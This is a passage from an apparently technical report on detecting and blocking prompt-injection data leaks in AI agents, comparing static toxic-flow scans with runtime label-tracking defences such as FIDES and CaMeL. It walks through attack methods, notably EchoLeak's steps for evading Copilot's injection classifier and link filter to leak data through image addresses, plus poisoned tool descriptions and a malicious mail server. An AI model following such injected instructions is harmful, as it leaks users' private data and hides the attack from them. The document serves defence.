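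*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) describes how analysts who sift through mostly false findings develop alert fatigue and may overlook the real ones. A long list of toxic flows poses a similar risk but can be easier to shorten. Alerts about code often need separate fixes, whereas toxic flows in one configuration share sources and sinks, so a single change can remove hundreds.

### Three ways to shorten the list

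Agent Scan once showed only the top three tools by default. Suppose a scanner ranked tools by the number of paths they appear in. In the example, read_mail, get_file_contents, create_pull_request and send_mail each appear in 12 of the 24 paths, so a list of three must omit one of them. If it omits create_pull_request, a user who removes the other three still has two paths to it, which start at fetch or list_issues and run through read_file. Removing the two sinks, create_pull_request and send_mail, would leave no paths. A short list is therefore more useful if it shows every tool in one role, such as all the sinks, instead of the tools that appear in the most paths.

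Ignoring a code is riskier. If a team's automated build fails on every finding, the team soon needs to exempt the findings it has accepted, and some scanners let it switch off a rule for the whole project. But TF001 is the code for every data leak. Suppose an agent reads public bug reports, can open a private repository that contains nothing sensitive, and posts comments on the public project. The team accepts this and ignores TF001. Later, a colleague connects the payroll database. The scanner finds that a stranger's bug report could now cause the agent to leak everyone's salary, but it reports this as TF001 too, so the build passes.

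The team would do better to record the source, holder and sink that it accepted, rather than only the smallest dangerous combination. A shopkeeper who has accepted read_mail with send_mail may later add read_file to let the agent check the accounts. The scanner finds no new minimal combination because the first two tools were already unsafe together, but a stranger's email could now get the agent to send out the accounts as well.

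Allowlisting approves a single tool. In Invariant Labs' scanner, an approved tool shows in green "even if issues are detected". The login-software company Stytch recommends allowlisting for genuine false alarms and gives a command that records the tool's name and hash, a fingerprint of its definition. The hash ties the approval to one version of the tool, but the danger also depends on which other tools the agent has. A user may approve fetch when the agent has only a web server, and the approval will remain after the user connects a mailbox.

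Cisco's documentation for its DefenseClaw software describes a gentler option: lowering the severity assigned to calls to an internal server while keeping the scanner running. This suits a server whose content only employees write. An internal support-ticket server, however, contains text written by customers, so being internal is a poor reason to trust what it returns.

### Which warnings come first

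Ranking keeps every warning but changes the order in which people read them. They could rank warnings by several facts about each path, but the evidence for using some of these facts is much better than for others.

The most important factor in ranking a warning is whether the sink can send data to an outsider, because otherwise no data leaks. Most of the critical findings in Kassis and colleagues' skill library came from rules that did not check this.

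The next ranking criterion is who can write to the source. Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 500 of their false findings by hand and attributed 27.6% to missing information about trust boundaries, for instance when only a privileged user could control the input. By analogy, a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone should rank above a repository that only colleagues can edit. They attributed only 1.4% of the false findings to misjudged sinks, but that figure probably doesn't carry over to agents. A code scanner looks for sinks with known names, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a model to label MCP tools, and it was least precise on sinks.

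The secrecy of the data affects how much damage an attack does more than how likely the attack is. Credentials belong at the top because a thief can use them to get into other systems. Ranking by secrecy rests mostly on common sense. Zhao and colleagues' ten attack chains carried different kinds of data, but the tools differed too, so we can't tell from the results whether models are less likely to leak secrets than other data.

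The same chains give only weak evidence that related tools leak more often, so relatedness should at most break ties.

When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to refuse a tool call, and a nightly job may read the same planted text many times. Human supervision offers less protection than people usually assume, however, since few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous request.

A scanner that combines these signals into a score should multiply them, so that a path to a sink no outsider can read scores zero, no matter how secret the data is. Adding the signals would leave such a path near the top of the list.

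### GitLab's three environments

GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* rates the places where GitLab's agents run. GitLab hosts software projects, and its "flows" are agent workflows that can run as automated jobs. The table below combines the document's lists of risk factors and controls, under the assumption that agents have every available tool.

| | Flows in automated jobs | Chat on the GitLab website | Agents in a code editor |
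|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | what the user can read in one top-level group of projects | everything the user can read on GitLab | the same, plus the local working directory |
| Outbound channels | writes to GitLab within the group; a sandbox blocks other traffic | writes to public and private GitLab projects | the same, plus unrestricted network access |
| Untrusted content | on shared installations, public material from outside the group | the same | the same, plus the internet |
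| Human approval | none | writes to GitLab | writes to GitLab and terminal commands |
| GitLab's verdict | lethal trifecta broken | full trifecta | full trifecta |

GitLab gives its best verdict to the only environment without human approval, because fixed limits on data and destinations protect it. A ranking that gave most weight to unattended operation would have put this environment first for repair. GitLab gives the other two environments the same verdict, but the signals above separate them. An agent in the editor can send data to any address and, in one of GitLab's attack examples, reads a developer's SSH key, so it should be fixed before the chat on the website.

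Keeping writes within the group doesn't prevent a leak if the group contains a public project. In another of GitLab's examples, an agent in an automated job reads an attacker's merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) on a public project, then posts an access token there as a comment. A company whose group is entirely private can rank the warning much lower than one that also publishes open-source code.

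GitLab also scans prompts for injections, but the default setting on GitLab.com only logs any it finds. Anyone ranking these warnings should check that setting before counting the scan as a control. The verdicts are GitLab's assessment of its own design, and GitLab gives no attack success rates for the three environments.

### Choosing the smallest removal

To break every toxic flow in a shared context, the user has to empty a whole role, and the smallest number of tools that will do it is

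min(|U|, |P|, |S|).

For the eight tools, the minimum is min(4, 3, 2) = 2, and the user can remove create_pull_request and send_mail. If fetch also counts as a sink, the minimum is min(4, 3, 3) = 3, and the user can remove either the three sinks or the three private-data holders.

Both choices remove the same number of tools, but they leave the agent with very different abilities. Without the sinks, it can still read files, repositories and mail, and can save a draft for the user to send. Without the holders, it can browse, list bug reports, write files, open pull requests and send mail, but it can't read the messages it might be answering. One way to compare the choices is to add up how often the agent calls each tool. Suppose that in a month it used fetch 60 times, read_file 50, read_mail 40, get_file_contents 30, list_issues 20, send_mail 10 and create_pull_request 5. Removing the sinks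 would lose 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 calls, the holders 120 and the sources 150. Most of the calls lost with the sinks are to fetch, so limiting the addresses it may open, instead of removing it, would lose even fewer.

Blocking destructive flows as well requires removing more tools. If the irreversible tools are write_file and send_mail, removing the two sinks still lets an attacker's text overwrite the user's files. The smallest fix for both kinds of flow is then to remove three tools (create_pull_request, send_mail and write_file), or four if fetch is also a sink.

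Reliability engineers call such a set of removals a minimal cut set. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to a scenario in which a hidden compromise makes agents destructive. In its model, one reliable authorisation check outside the agent cuts every route. Defenders who can't guarantee such a shared control have to block two or three separate channels together. The paper adds that "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable". In the eight-tool example, deleting send_mail is easy to enforce, but telling the model to ignore strangers' instructions doesn't guarantee that the sources are cut.

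Some users can avoid removing tools permanently. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority, and proposes exposing high-risk tools only when the task needs them and someone has authorised their use. The timing matters for toxic flows, because if the agent has already read a stranger's message and a private file, exposing send_mail even briefly completes the path.

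GitLab suggests splitting a code-review agent in two. A reader agent examines the merge request and passes its analysis to a writer agent, whose only tool posts comments. GitLab acknowledges that an injection may degrade or break the analysis, but says the writer can't execute the attacker's commands because it never sees the original text. The split protects the writer's tool from direct commands, but data can still leak because the reader in GitLab's example can also open files. An injected instruction could make it copy a confidential file into its analysis, which the writer would then post. Fixed reply fields would help here too, but would further reduce quality.

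### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta turned this reasoning into a rule for designers. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

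An agent that needs all three in one session should run only under supervision by a person or another reliable form of validation.

Meta uses a mail assistant to illustrate each configuration. With B and C only, it processes mail from trusted senders. With A and C only, it runs in a test environment without real data. With A and B only, it writes to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent might start with A and C to browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems.

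The rule is a version of emptying a role, but its properties are broader than the three roles in toxic-flow analysis, since B includes sensitive systems and C includes any change of state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because his own trifecta covers only data theft. He also thought that *The Attacker Moves Second* strengthened the case for the rule. In that paper, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported success rate for attackers was near zero for the majority.

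Willison then pointed out that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted inputs and state changes as safe, although an agent with no private data can still do damage by following a stranger's instructions. One of the rule's creators answered that property B covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without B could change only things of little consequence. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk", and the creator described the rule as a minimum bar. Under this broader reading of B, an agent that reads web pages and can overwrite the user's files has all three properties, which a designer who reads B as "private data" would miss.

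Other critics objected that a useful general assistant needs all three properties, so in practice the rule requires human approval, which people give too readily. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for background work. It is researching oversight agents as an alternative, but these would rely on models that an attacker may also try to manipulate.

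The rule works best at the design stage, when it is easy to choose two properties. For an existing agent, it doesn't show which property would be easiest to give up, but the removal count and usage figures can. Starting a new session also may not reset an agent with long-term memory, since it can carry content over from earlier sessions.

### Reporting only what changed

After dealing with the first report, a user may want to see only what has changed. Invariant Labs' scanner already flags changes to tool descriptions with warning W003. Stytch suggests saving scan results with a project's code so that anyone reviewing a proposed change sees the new findings. Agent Scan's regular company-wide scans could give a security team the same comparison.

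Comparing yes-or-no verdicts before and after a change can miss new risks. Suppose the agent has seven of the eight tools, all except send_mail. It already has a toxic flow through create_pull_request, so adding send_mail leaves the verdict unchanged, even though the number of paths doubles from 12 to 24. Comparing the lists of tools in each role would show one new sink, and would also show the shopkeeper's new access to the accounts.

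Reporting only changes means treating everything the first scan found as accepted. If nobody acted on that first report, later scans may never show the worst path again. They will also report nothing when a repository becomes public. An expiry date on each accepted warning would limit both problems. A new version of the scanner can also relabel tools that haven't changed and report them as changes, and a team should review those differences separately from its own edits.

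### Letting a model sort the findings

Models could take over some of the sorting, though the evidence again comes from code scanning. SASTBENCH contains 299 known vulnerabilities and 2,438 scanner findings that Feiglin and Dar treat as false, though a few may be real. They asked agents built on 2025 models to separate the two groups. The best overall, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 16.9% and a recall of 58.2%. It would have cut the list from 2,737 findings to about 1,030 but discarded about 125 of the 299 real vulnerabilities. Newer models may well do better, but these results would justify using a model only to order the list, not to delete findings from it.

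Sajadi and colleagues tried improving the scanner's rules instead. Their refinements removed 81.8% of the 500 false findings they had studied, but only 15.8% of the paths and locations in the full set, and also removed one of the eight true findings. Many of the patterns depended on facts about a single project. The researchers then asked two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, to adapt the rules to 50 new cases. The agents succeeded in 56% and 62% of cases with the researchers' refinements as templates, and in 28% without them.

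This approach produces a rule that people can read and test, whereas a model that judges each finding has to do so again at every scan. A team could treat toxic flows the same way. For example, a model might propose a rule that send_mail reaches only colleagues, and the team would adopt it after an administrator checked the mail server's settings.

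## What does tracking labels at runtime add to a static scan?

A static scan labels what tools could do, so the shopkeeper whose agent has both read_mail and send_mail gets the same warning from every scan, whether or not a hostile message ever arrives. Runtime label propagation instead uses a program outside the model to label each piece of data that enters the agent's context, copy those labels to whatever the model writes next, and check them before each outbound call. The agent can keep both tools, and the program intervenes only when a particular message would complete a toxic flow.

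### Labels and the join rule

Each value carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. Integrity is T (trusted) or U (untrusted, meaning that an attacker may have written some of it). Confidentiality is L (low, or public) or H (high, or secret). The notation T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H means that U is stricter than T and H is stricter than L. A value made from several others takes the strictest label among them, separately for integrity and confidentiality. This operation is the join, written ⊔:

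T ⊔ U = U, and L ⊔ H = H, so (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H).

An email that quotes a stranger's web page and a salary file is therefore both untrusted and secret.

Ordered labels that combine in this way form a lattice. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses such labels, and traces the idea to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. The four combined labels run from (T, L) at the bottom to (U, H) at the top. The top label corresponds to a sink that has both marks in the tool graph, but it records what has reached the sink rather than what could.

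The basic algorithm in FIDES works like this:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start with the label (T, L).
2. When a tool returns data, the program gives the result the join of the labels on the data, on the call and on its arguments.
3. When the result enters the context, the context takes the join of its old label and the result's.
4. Everything the model writes next, including the name and arguments of a tool call, takes the context's label.
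5. Before running a call, the program compares its labels with a policy for that tool. If the call fails the check, the program refuses it or asks the user.

Joining labels gives the same result in either order, so the check also covers a session in which the agent reads the salary file before the hostile email.

### Two sessions, one warning

A simple policy for the same eight tools would block an outbound call if the context's label is (U, H) and otherwise allow it. This is a simplified version of the policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which allows an outbound call if the agent chose it in a trusted context or if every recipient may read the data.

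In the harmless session, the user asks the agent to mail the budget file to Dana in accounts. In the attacked session, the user asks it to compare a supplier's web page with the budget, and the page contains an instruction to mail the budget to a stranger.

| Session | Call | Context label after the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | read_file opens the budget | (T, H) | allowed |
| Harmless | send_mail writes to Dana | (T, H) | allowed, because no stranger's text is in the context |
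| Attacked | fetch opens the supplier's page | (U, L) | allowed |
| Attacked | read_file opens the budget | (U, H) | allowed, because nothing leaves |
| Attacked | send_mail writes to the stranger | (U, H) | blocked |

A static scan run before either session would report the same 24 paths, including the one from fetch through read_file to send_mail. The runtime check stops only the second session, and it doesn't depend on whether the supplier's page looks suspicious. The attacker can reword the instruction without changing the page's label.

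A destructive flow needs a stricter policy because it involves no private data. The program would allow write_file only in a trusted context, whatever the confidentiality label, so the agent could not overwrite a file after reading the supplier's page.

### Over-tainting

Suppose the supplier's page contains only prices, and the user reads the comparison and asks the agent to mail the budget to Dana. The context's label is still (U, H), so the program blocks the message even though the user asked for it and no attacker influenced it. This over-tainting happens because everything the model writes inherits the label once the context holds untrusted text, and a join never lowers a label, so it persists for the rest of the session. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this "label creep" and warns that it can make an agent unusable without safe rules for relaxing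 labels.

Finer confidentiality labels help here. Instead of H, the budget can carry a list of the people who may read it, and the join of two lists is the people on both. If Dana is on the budget's list, the message may go to her even from an untrusted context, since she would learn nothing new. In an example from Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, an agent may, without asking anyone, send Marco a summary that draws on Priya's email if Priya had copied him in. This policy limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one, since an attacker could still make the agent send Dana a confusing message.

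Costa and colleagues measured how plain label tracking affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments and injected instructions that try to divert the agent. Without checks, a basic GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. With checks, those rates fell to 37.5% and 20%. The completion rate for travel tasks hardly changed, because many travel tools could act on untrusted text as long as no confidential data went to the wrong reader.

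*Ghost in the Agent* suggests that much of this blocking is unnecessary. Its 400 test scenarios include 140 controls in which the attacker's text never influences the outbound call. FIDES's labels flagged 94 of them (67%), while the paper's own system, NeuroTaint, flagged one. On 14 other controls, which mix several sources or overlap in topic, NeuroTaint flagged all 14 and FIDES flagged nine. The same researchers designed NeuroTaint and the test, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other data.

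### Keeping untrusted text in variables

FIDES reduces over-tainting by keeping some tool results out of the context of the planner, the model that chooses the next call. When a result would raise the context's label, the program stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to mail Dana the text of the supplier's page, the planner sees a name such as `#fetch_0` and calls send_mail with Dana's address and that name as the body. The program fills in the text just before sending the message. The context and the recipient both stay trusted because the planner never sees the page's text, though an instruction on the page can still reach Dana's inbox.

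Summarizing a page takes a further step because a model has to read it. FIDES passes the variable holding the page to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores that model's answer in another variable. Willison proposed this division in 2023 and called it "dual LLM". A hostile page can still spoil the summary, for instance by including an instruction to leave it empty.

Some tasks depend on what the text says. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry if the mail contains a meeting request. The planner has to find out whether there is one before it can choose the next call. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which carries at most one bit, and a policy can accept an untrusted bit where it would reject an untrusted sentence. A choice from eight options would carry up to three bits (log₂ 8). Costa and colleagues left such restricted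 answers out of their AgentDojo tests because they had found that most tasks did not need them.

Variables don't help when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a file that says how to pay a bill. Costa and colleagues class about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data in the environment, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, concludes that most defences can't support tasks of this kind.

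### CaMeL, which plans before it reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL has the planner write the whole plan before it sees any tool result. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planner, a privileged model, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, and a quarantined model extracts items such as an email address from untrusted text. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each call, it runs a policy, a small Python function that allows or refuses the call based on those tags.

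The tags are necessary because a fixed plan doesn't protect the values used in it. If the plan is to find Bob's address in the channel messages and write to him, an attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step but can supply a false address. The tag marks the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block it as a recipient.

The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output before it sees any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the default tool descriptions in two benchmarks did not specify this format. The researchers had to add a full description of the output to every tool before the agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a company's own tools but less so for someone who adds a new MCP server every week.

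### AgentArmor, which estimates influence

FIDES and CaMeL assume that anything a model reads may influence everything it writes. AgentArmor, which Wang and colleagues built at ByteDance, tries to identify which inputs actually influenced each action. It records the agent's run as a graph, uses a language model to infer which earlier messages each tool call depended on, and passes labels along only those edges. Labels join as in FIDES, with low, middle and high levels. In the harmless session, with a clean supplier page, such an analysis could conclude that the message to Dana depended on the user's request and the budget file but not on the page, and allow it.

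This avoids much of the blocking but gives up the guarantee. The analysing model reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can provoke it into making mistakes. Most of AgentArmor's failures came from requests such as reading a landlord's notice and following it precisely, where an injected instruction looked like part of the job. AgentArmor can forbid such requests altogether, which stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. It also rejects the whole run when it finds a violation, so an attacker who can't steal data may still stop the agent from working.

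NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry belong to the same family. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry as tracking whether untrusted sources influenced a sensitive argument. Ji and colleagues' path rules don't estimate influence.

### Scores on AgentDojo

Three research groups' results on AgentDojo allow a rough comparison. The tests used different models and attacks, so each row is best compared with its own undefended agent. Task completion was measured in sessions without an attack. The last group's results come from *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which tested the defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small.

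| System | Tested by | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| CaMeL | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 48% | 73% |
| CaMeL | Xu and colleagues, 15 models | 0.14% (20 of 13,935) | 24.9% | 59.4% |
| AgentArmor | Wang and colleagues | 3% | 72% | 73% |
| CapLite | Xu and colleagues, 15 models | 0 of 13,935 | 28.1% | 59.4% |

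The FIDES percentages are averages over the four environments. The basic agent with label checks but no variables averaged 42%, which is 42 points lower than without the checks. Hiding data in variables recovered eight of those points. The gain also depends on the model. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate was 16 points higher than that of the basic agent with the same checks.

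FIDES's count of zero successful attacks excludes three that AgentDojo's own scoring counted. The researchers inspected these and concluded that either the scoring was wrong or the policy permitted the action. More importantly, they labelled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, whereas an operator has no such list of where attackers will write. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but gives little indication of how often the labels will be right.

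Variables alone do not stop every attack. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES let through 21 genuine attacks, compared with 152 for the undefended agent, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions it found there.

AgentArmor has by far the highest task completion rate, but it is the only system in the table that an attacker might manipulate with persuasive text. Its 3% attack success rate was measured on AgentDojo's standard attacks, and attacks adapted to each defence broke most of the published defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested. For an agent that handles payroll, FIDES or CaMeL may be the better choice despite their lower completion rates.

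CaMeL performs poorly on small models because they write code poorly. Xu and colleagues report that more than 15% of its programs failed to run on eight of the 15 models, and 68% failed on one model. CaMeL used 93.7 thousand tokens per task, compared with 28 thousand for the undefended agent, partly because it kept trying to repair broken programs. FIDES can also be expensive. In tests on agents that operate a desktop computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that paid models for one evaluation cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

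### Approvals instead of failures

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, think these comparisons treat label tracking unfairly. An undefended agent in the benchmark may send money without asking, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before any consequential call. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs, on the assumption that a program has to ask only when a call fails its policy. With the o3-mini model they found:

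| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Tracks labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner which policies apply and what label its context has, so the planner can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. It can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes the data's label from untrusted (U) to trusted (T). If a benign email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each call.

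A single endorsement can authorise many actions. If the email contained an eleventh job in small print, endorsing the email would authorise that job too, and the agent would no longer ask. The researchers counted approvals by assuming that people would approve the right calls, and did not test this with users. Still, because people approve prompts so readily, fewer and better-placed prompts are probably worth having. Prudentia has no equivalent for secrecy, which would be a blanket permission to release private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the particular message.

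### Who writes the policy

In some runtime defences, the agent's own model writes the rules that the program then enforces. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, in which the model writes a list of permitted calls, a graph of planned calls and a set of constraints, respectively. The defences let through 676, 435 and 214 attacks out of 13,935. CaMeL's model also writes a program, but the policies that check it are fixed, and when the model makes a mistake, the task usually fails without leaking anything.

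CapLite doesn't rely on the model to set the policy. It uses fixed rules to sort tools into those that read and those that write, based on each tool's name, description and input schema. The planner commits to a list of write calls before the agent reads any tool result. Each recipient, amount or address in those calls must exactly match a value in the user's request. In the attacked session, the stranger's address is not in the request, so the agent can't send the message. CapLite used 17.1 thousand tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent.

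This protection controls where data goes more than what it contains. A model still writes each message body after reading untrusted text, so an injected instruction could put private details into a message the user requested. This would be a leak if the user had asked the agent to answer a customer, though it is harmless if the recipient is Dana. CapLite also refuses any tool whose name and description contain no verb it recognises, and it fails tasks where the recipient's address appears only in a file.

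### Flow rules

A simpler runtime check looks at the order of calls and ignores the data. Invariant Labs' guardrails work this way. Its proposed limit of one repository per session is a flow rule that doesn't require labeling the text of issues. Costa and colleagues point out that their loop could check such rules too, by recording calls alongside the labels. In *The Lethal Trifecta*, the company Archestra advertises a related product that tightens or relaxes what an agent may do based on the state of its context and the trust level of tool output.

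Flow rules are easy to write for one known danger but tedious to write as a general defence. In the eight-tool example, covering every sequence of named tools would take 44 separate rules. Twenty assignments of tools to roles use three different tools and can run in two orders, and the other four use one tool as both source and holder, so each has only one order. A single rule that refers to roles would replace all 44, but it would need the same labels as the static scan and would be as coarse as those labels.

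### The two approaches compared

| | Static scan | Runtime label tracking |
|---|---|---|
| When it reports | before the agent runs | just before the dangerous call |
| Rarely used paths | reports every path among the tools it lists | stops a rare path when a session takes it |
| Labels | roles for each tool | a label on each result and a policy for each tool |
| Effort | one command, then sorting warnings | changes to the agent's program, plus ongoing failures and approvals |
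| Who can deploy it | anyone with the configuration file | whoever controls the agent's program or a gateway in front of the tools |

Both approaches depend on labels, but a missing label affects them differently. If nobody labels list_issues as an untrusted source, the scan still warns about the configuration, because fetch, get_file_contents and read_mail remain as sources. At runtime, however, the issue's text enters the context as trusted, and the program allows a repeat of the Pacman attack. When several tools fill each role, a missing label seldom changes a scan's verdict, but attacks that enter through the unlabelled tool can get past the runtime defence.

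A wrongly added label has the opposite effect. If read_file carries the source label by mistake, the scan prints a few more paths under a warning the user already had. The runtime check would block the harmless session with Dana, and every other session in which the agent opens a file and then sends it outside. Operators will be tempted to loosen labels that interrupt their work, and a scan creates less of that temptation.

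A scan before launch can find a problem while the design is still easy to change, so the team can, for example, move send_mail to a separate agent. With runtime checks alone, the team may learn of the problem only when a nightly job stops halfway, with nobody there to approve the call. However, runtime checks can more easily catch changes made after the scan, such as a private repository becoming public.

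Label tracking takes more work to install than a static scan. Microsoft divides the job into three parts: tools have to pass labels from their arguments to their results, the agent's program has to pass them from results to later calls, and a policy engine has to check each call. Costa and colleagues wrote wrapper functions around AgentDojo's tools to attach the labels. Someone who uses Cursor or Claude Desktop can't rebuild the program this way. They could put a gateway between the application and its MCP servers and have it keep one label for the whole session, but it would not see files that the application opens with its built-in tools.

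A shell is also hard to handle with label tracking, because it can read and upload a file in one command. The cautious policy is to allow shell commands only in a trusted context, but a coding agent then couldn't run tests after reading a public bug report.

Most people who assemble an agent from other people's servers can run a static scan today but can't track labels at runtime. A scan alone is not enough for a company that builds its own agent and gives it valuable data.

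 A warning that nobody acts on blocks nothing, and a runtime check protects the paths the company has decided to keep.

### Is toxic-flow analysis a hybrid of the two?

Invariant Labs describes a hybrid framework that can also use runtime data from monitoring agents in production, though the preview it released in July 2025 was a static scan. Monitoring is weaker than tracking labels because its data can improve a later analysis, while FIDES and CaMeL check a call before it runs and can refuse it.

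Runtime logs could still improve a scan by revealing tools the scanner missed, such as a built-in shell, or by showing that a vaguely described tool returns text written by strangers. But a flow's absence from the logs is a poor reason to remove a path. An agent might go three months without sending mail after opening a web page only because no user asked it to, and an attacker could put that request in a page tomorrow. A scanner should therefore use logs to add roles and edges, and remove an edge only when a program enforces the separation.

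CaMeLoT is a fuller hybrid because it adds a static check to CaMeL, after the model writes its plan and before the interpreter runs it. The plan is a program, so its edges are visible in the code, as they aren't in an ordinary agent's tool list. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite set of states and label each variable by its origin. They then test the plan against rules with a model checker, a program that explores every possible path through those states. One rule forbids the agent from sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient.

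Suppose the user asks the agent to find the accountant's address on a web page and mail her the budget. The plan would call fetch, have the quarantined model extract an address, and pass it to send_mail. The checker would reject the plan before any tool ran and return the offending path, so the planner could try again, perhaps by asking the user for the address. A plan that mailed the budget to an address in the user's request would pass. The scan of the eight tools gives the same warning in both cases.

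Some facts, such as who may read a particular file, aren't known when CaMeLoT checks a plan, so it leaves them to CaMeL's checks during the run. It also treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, which keeps it from missing a violation but can block a safe plan. It works only for agents that write their plans in advance, so it can't replace a scan of a configuration in Cursor or Claude Desktop, where the model chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one.

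## Which leaks do not appear in a graph of labelled tools?

Suppose the user of the eight-tool agent removes send_mail and create_pull_request and limits fetch to a few approved addresses. No remaining tool can carry data to a stranger, so a scan finds no toxic flow. But if the chat application displays images from the web, the agent can still leak the budget file by putting its contents in the address of an image on a stranger's server. The application requests every image whose address appears in an answer, and it does so without a tool call, so the tool graph has no node for the request.

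A graph can also lack an edge or have a wrong or outdated label. Some information leaks without any data passing along an edge, and some attacks harm the user without leaking anything.

### Sources and sinks that are not tools

The best-documented leak through a chat window is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and passing the results to a language model. Anyone can send an employee an email, so Copilot had an untrusted source as well as private data. It couldn't send mail itself, however, and a scan of its tools would probably have found no sink. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack:

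1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's injection classifier. The email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot's search would retrieve it for a wide range of questions.
2. When the employee asked about one of those topics, the instructions made the model put the most sensitive item in its context into the address of an image.
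3. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared. The page permitted images only from listed domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch outside addresses on request, and it relayed the data to the attacker's server.

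The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw at most a broken image. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and that nobody found evidence of its use against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

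Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was a first holds only in that the user didn't have to click anything or point the chatbot at a malicious page. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of later Copilot flaws, traces leaks through images back to Bing Chat in 2023.

A scanner can represent the chat window as an extra sink that every tool can reach. For the agent at the start of this section, that gives 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 role assignments where the scan had found none. Whether the chat window should be labelled a sink depends on the application, though. In late 2025, Embrace The Red found that Copilot could display a web page inside its answer, and that the page could leak an email by requesting a font from an attacker's server. Copilot's host applications permitted different domains, so an answer that was safe in one could leak in another. Microsoft finished fixing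 this on 5 March 2026.

A tool's description can bring untrusted text into the context without any tool call. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a client requests each server's list of tools when it connects, so a malicious description can steer the model before the agent has called anything. For example, an agent might have read_file, send_mail and a calculator with a poisoned description. A stranger can't write the output of any of these tools, so U is empty under the three-question test, even though the attacker's text is already in the context.

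*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind the tool census) tested poisoned descriptions on ten combinations of application and model, with 15 trials each. The attack succeeded in an average of 89.3% of trials. It always succeeded against GPT-4o in a bare test application and never in Cursor. Adding Cursor's system prompt to the test application cut the success rate there to 6.7%. The models date from 2025, but the result suggests that the application's own instructions matter as well as the model. Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2025) propose verifying the integrity of descriptions, but like the checksums against rug pulls, this can't catch a description that was malicious from the start.

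### A server that sends data out by itself

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a mail server package, was copying every message to its developer. The package was a copy of the official server from Postmark, an email delivery company. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the sixteenth added one line that put the package developer's address in the blind-copy field.

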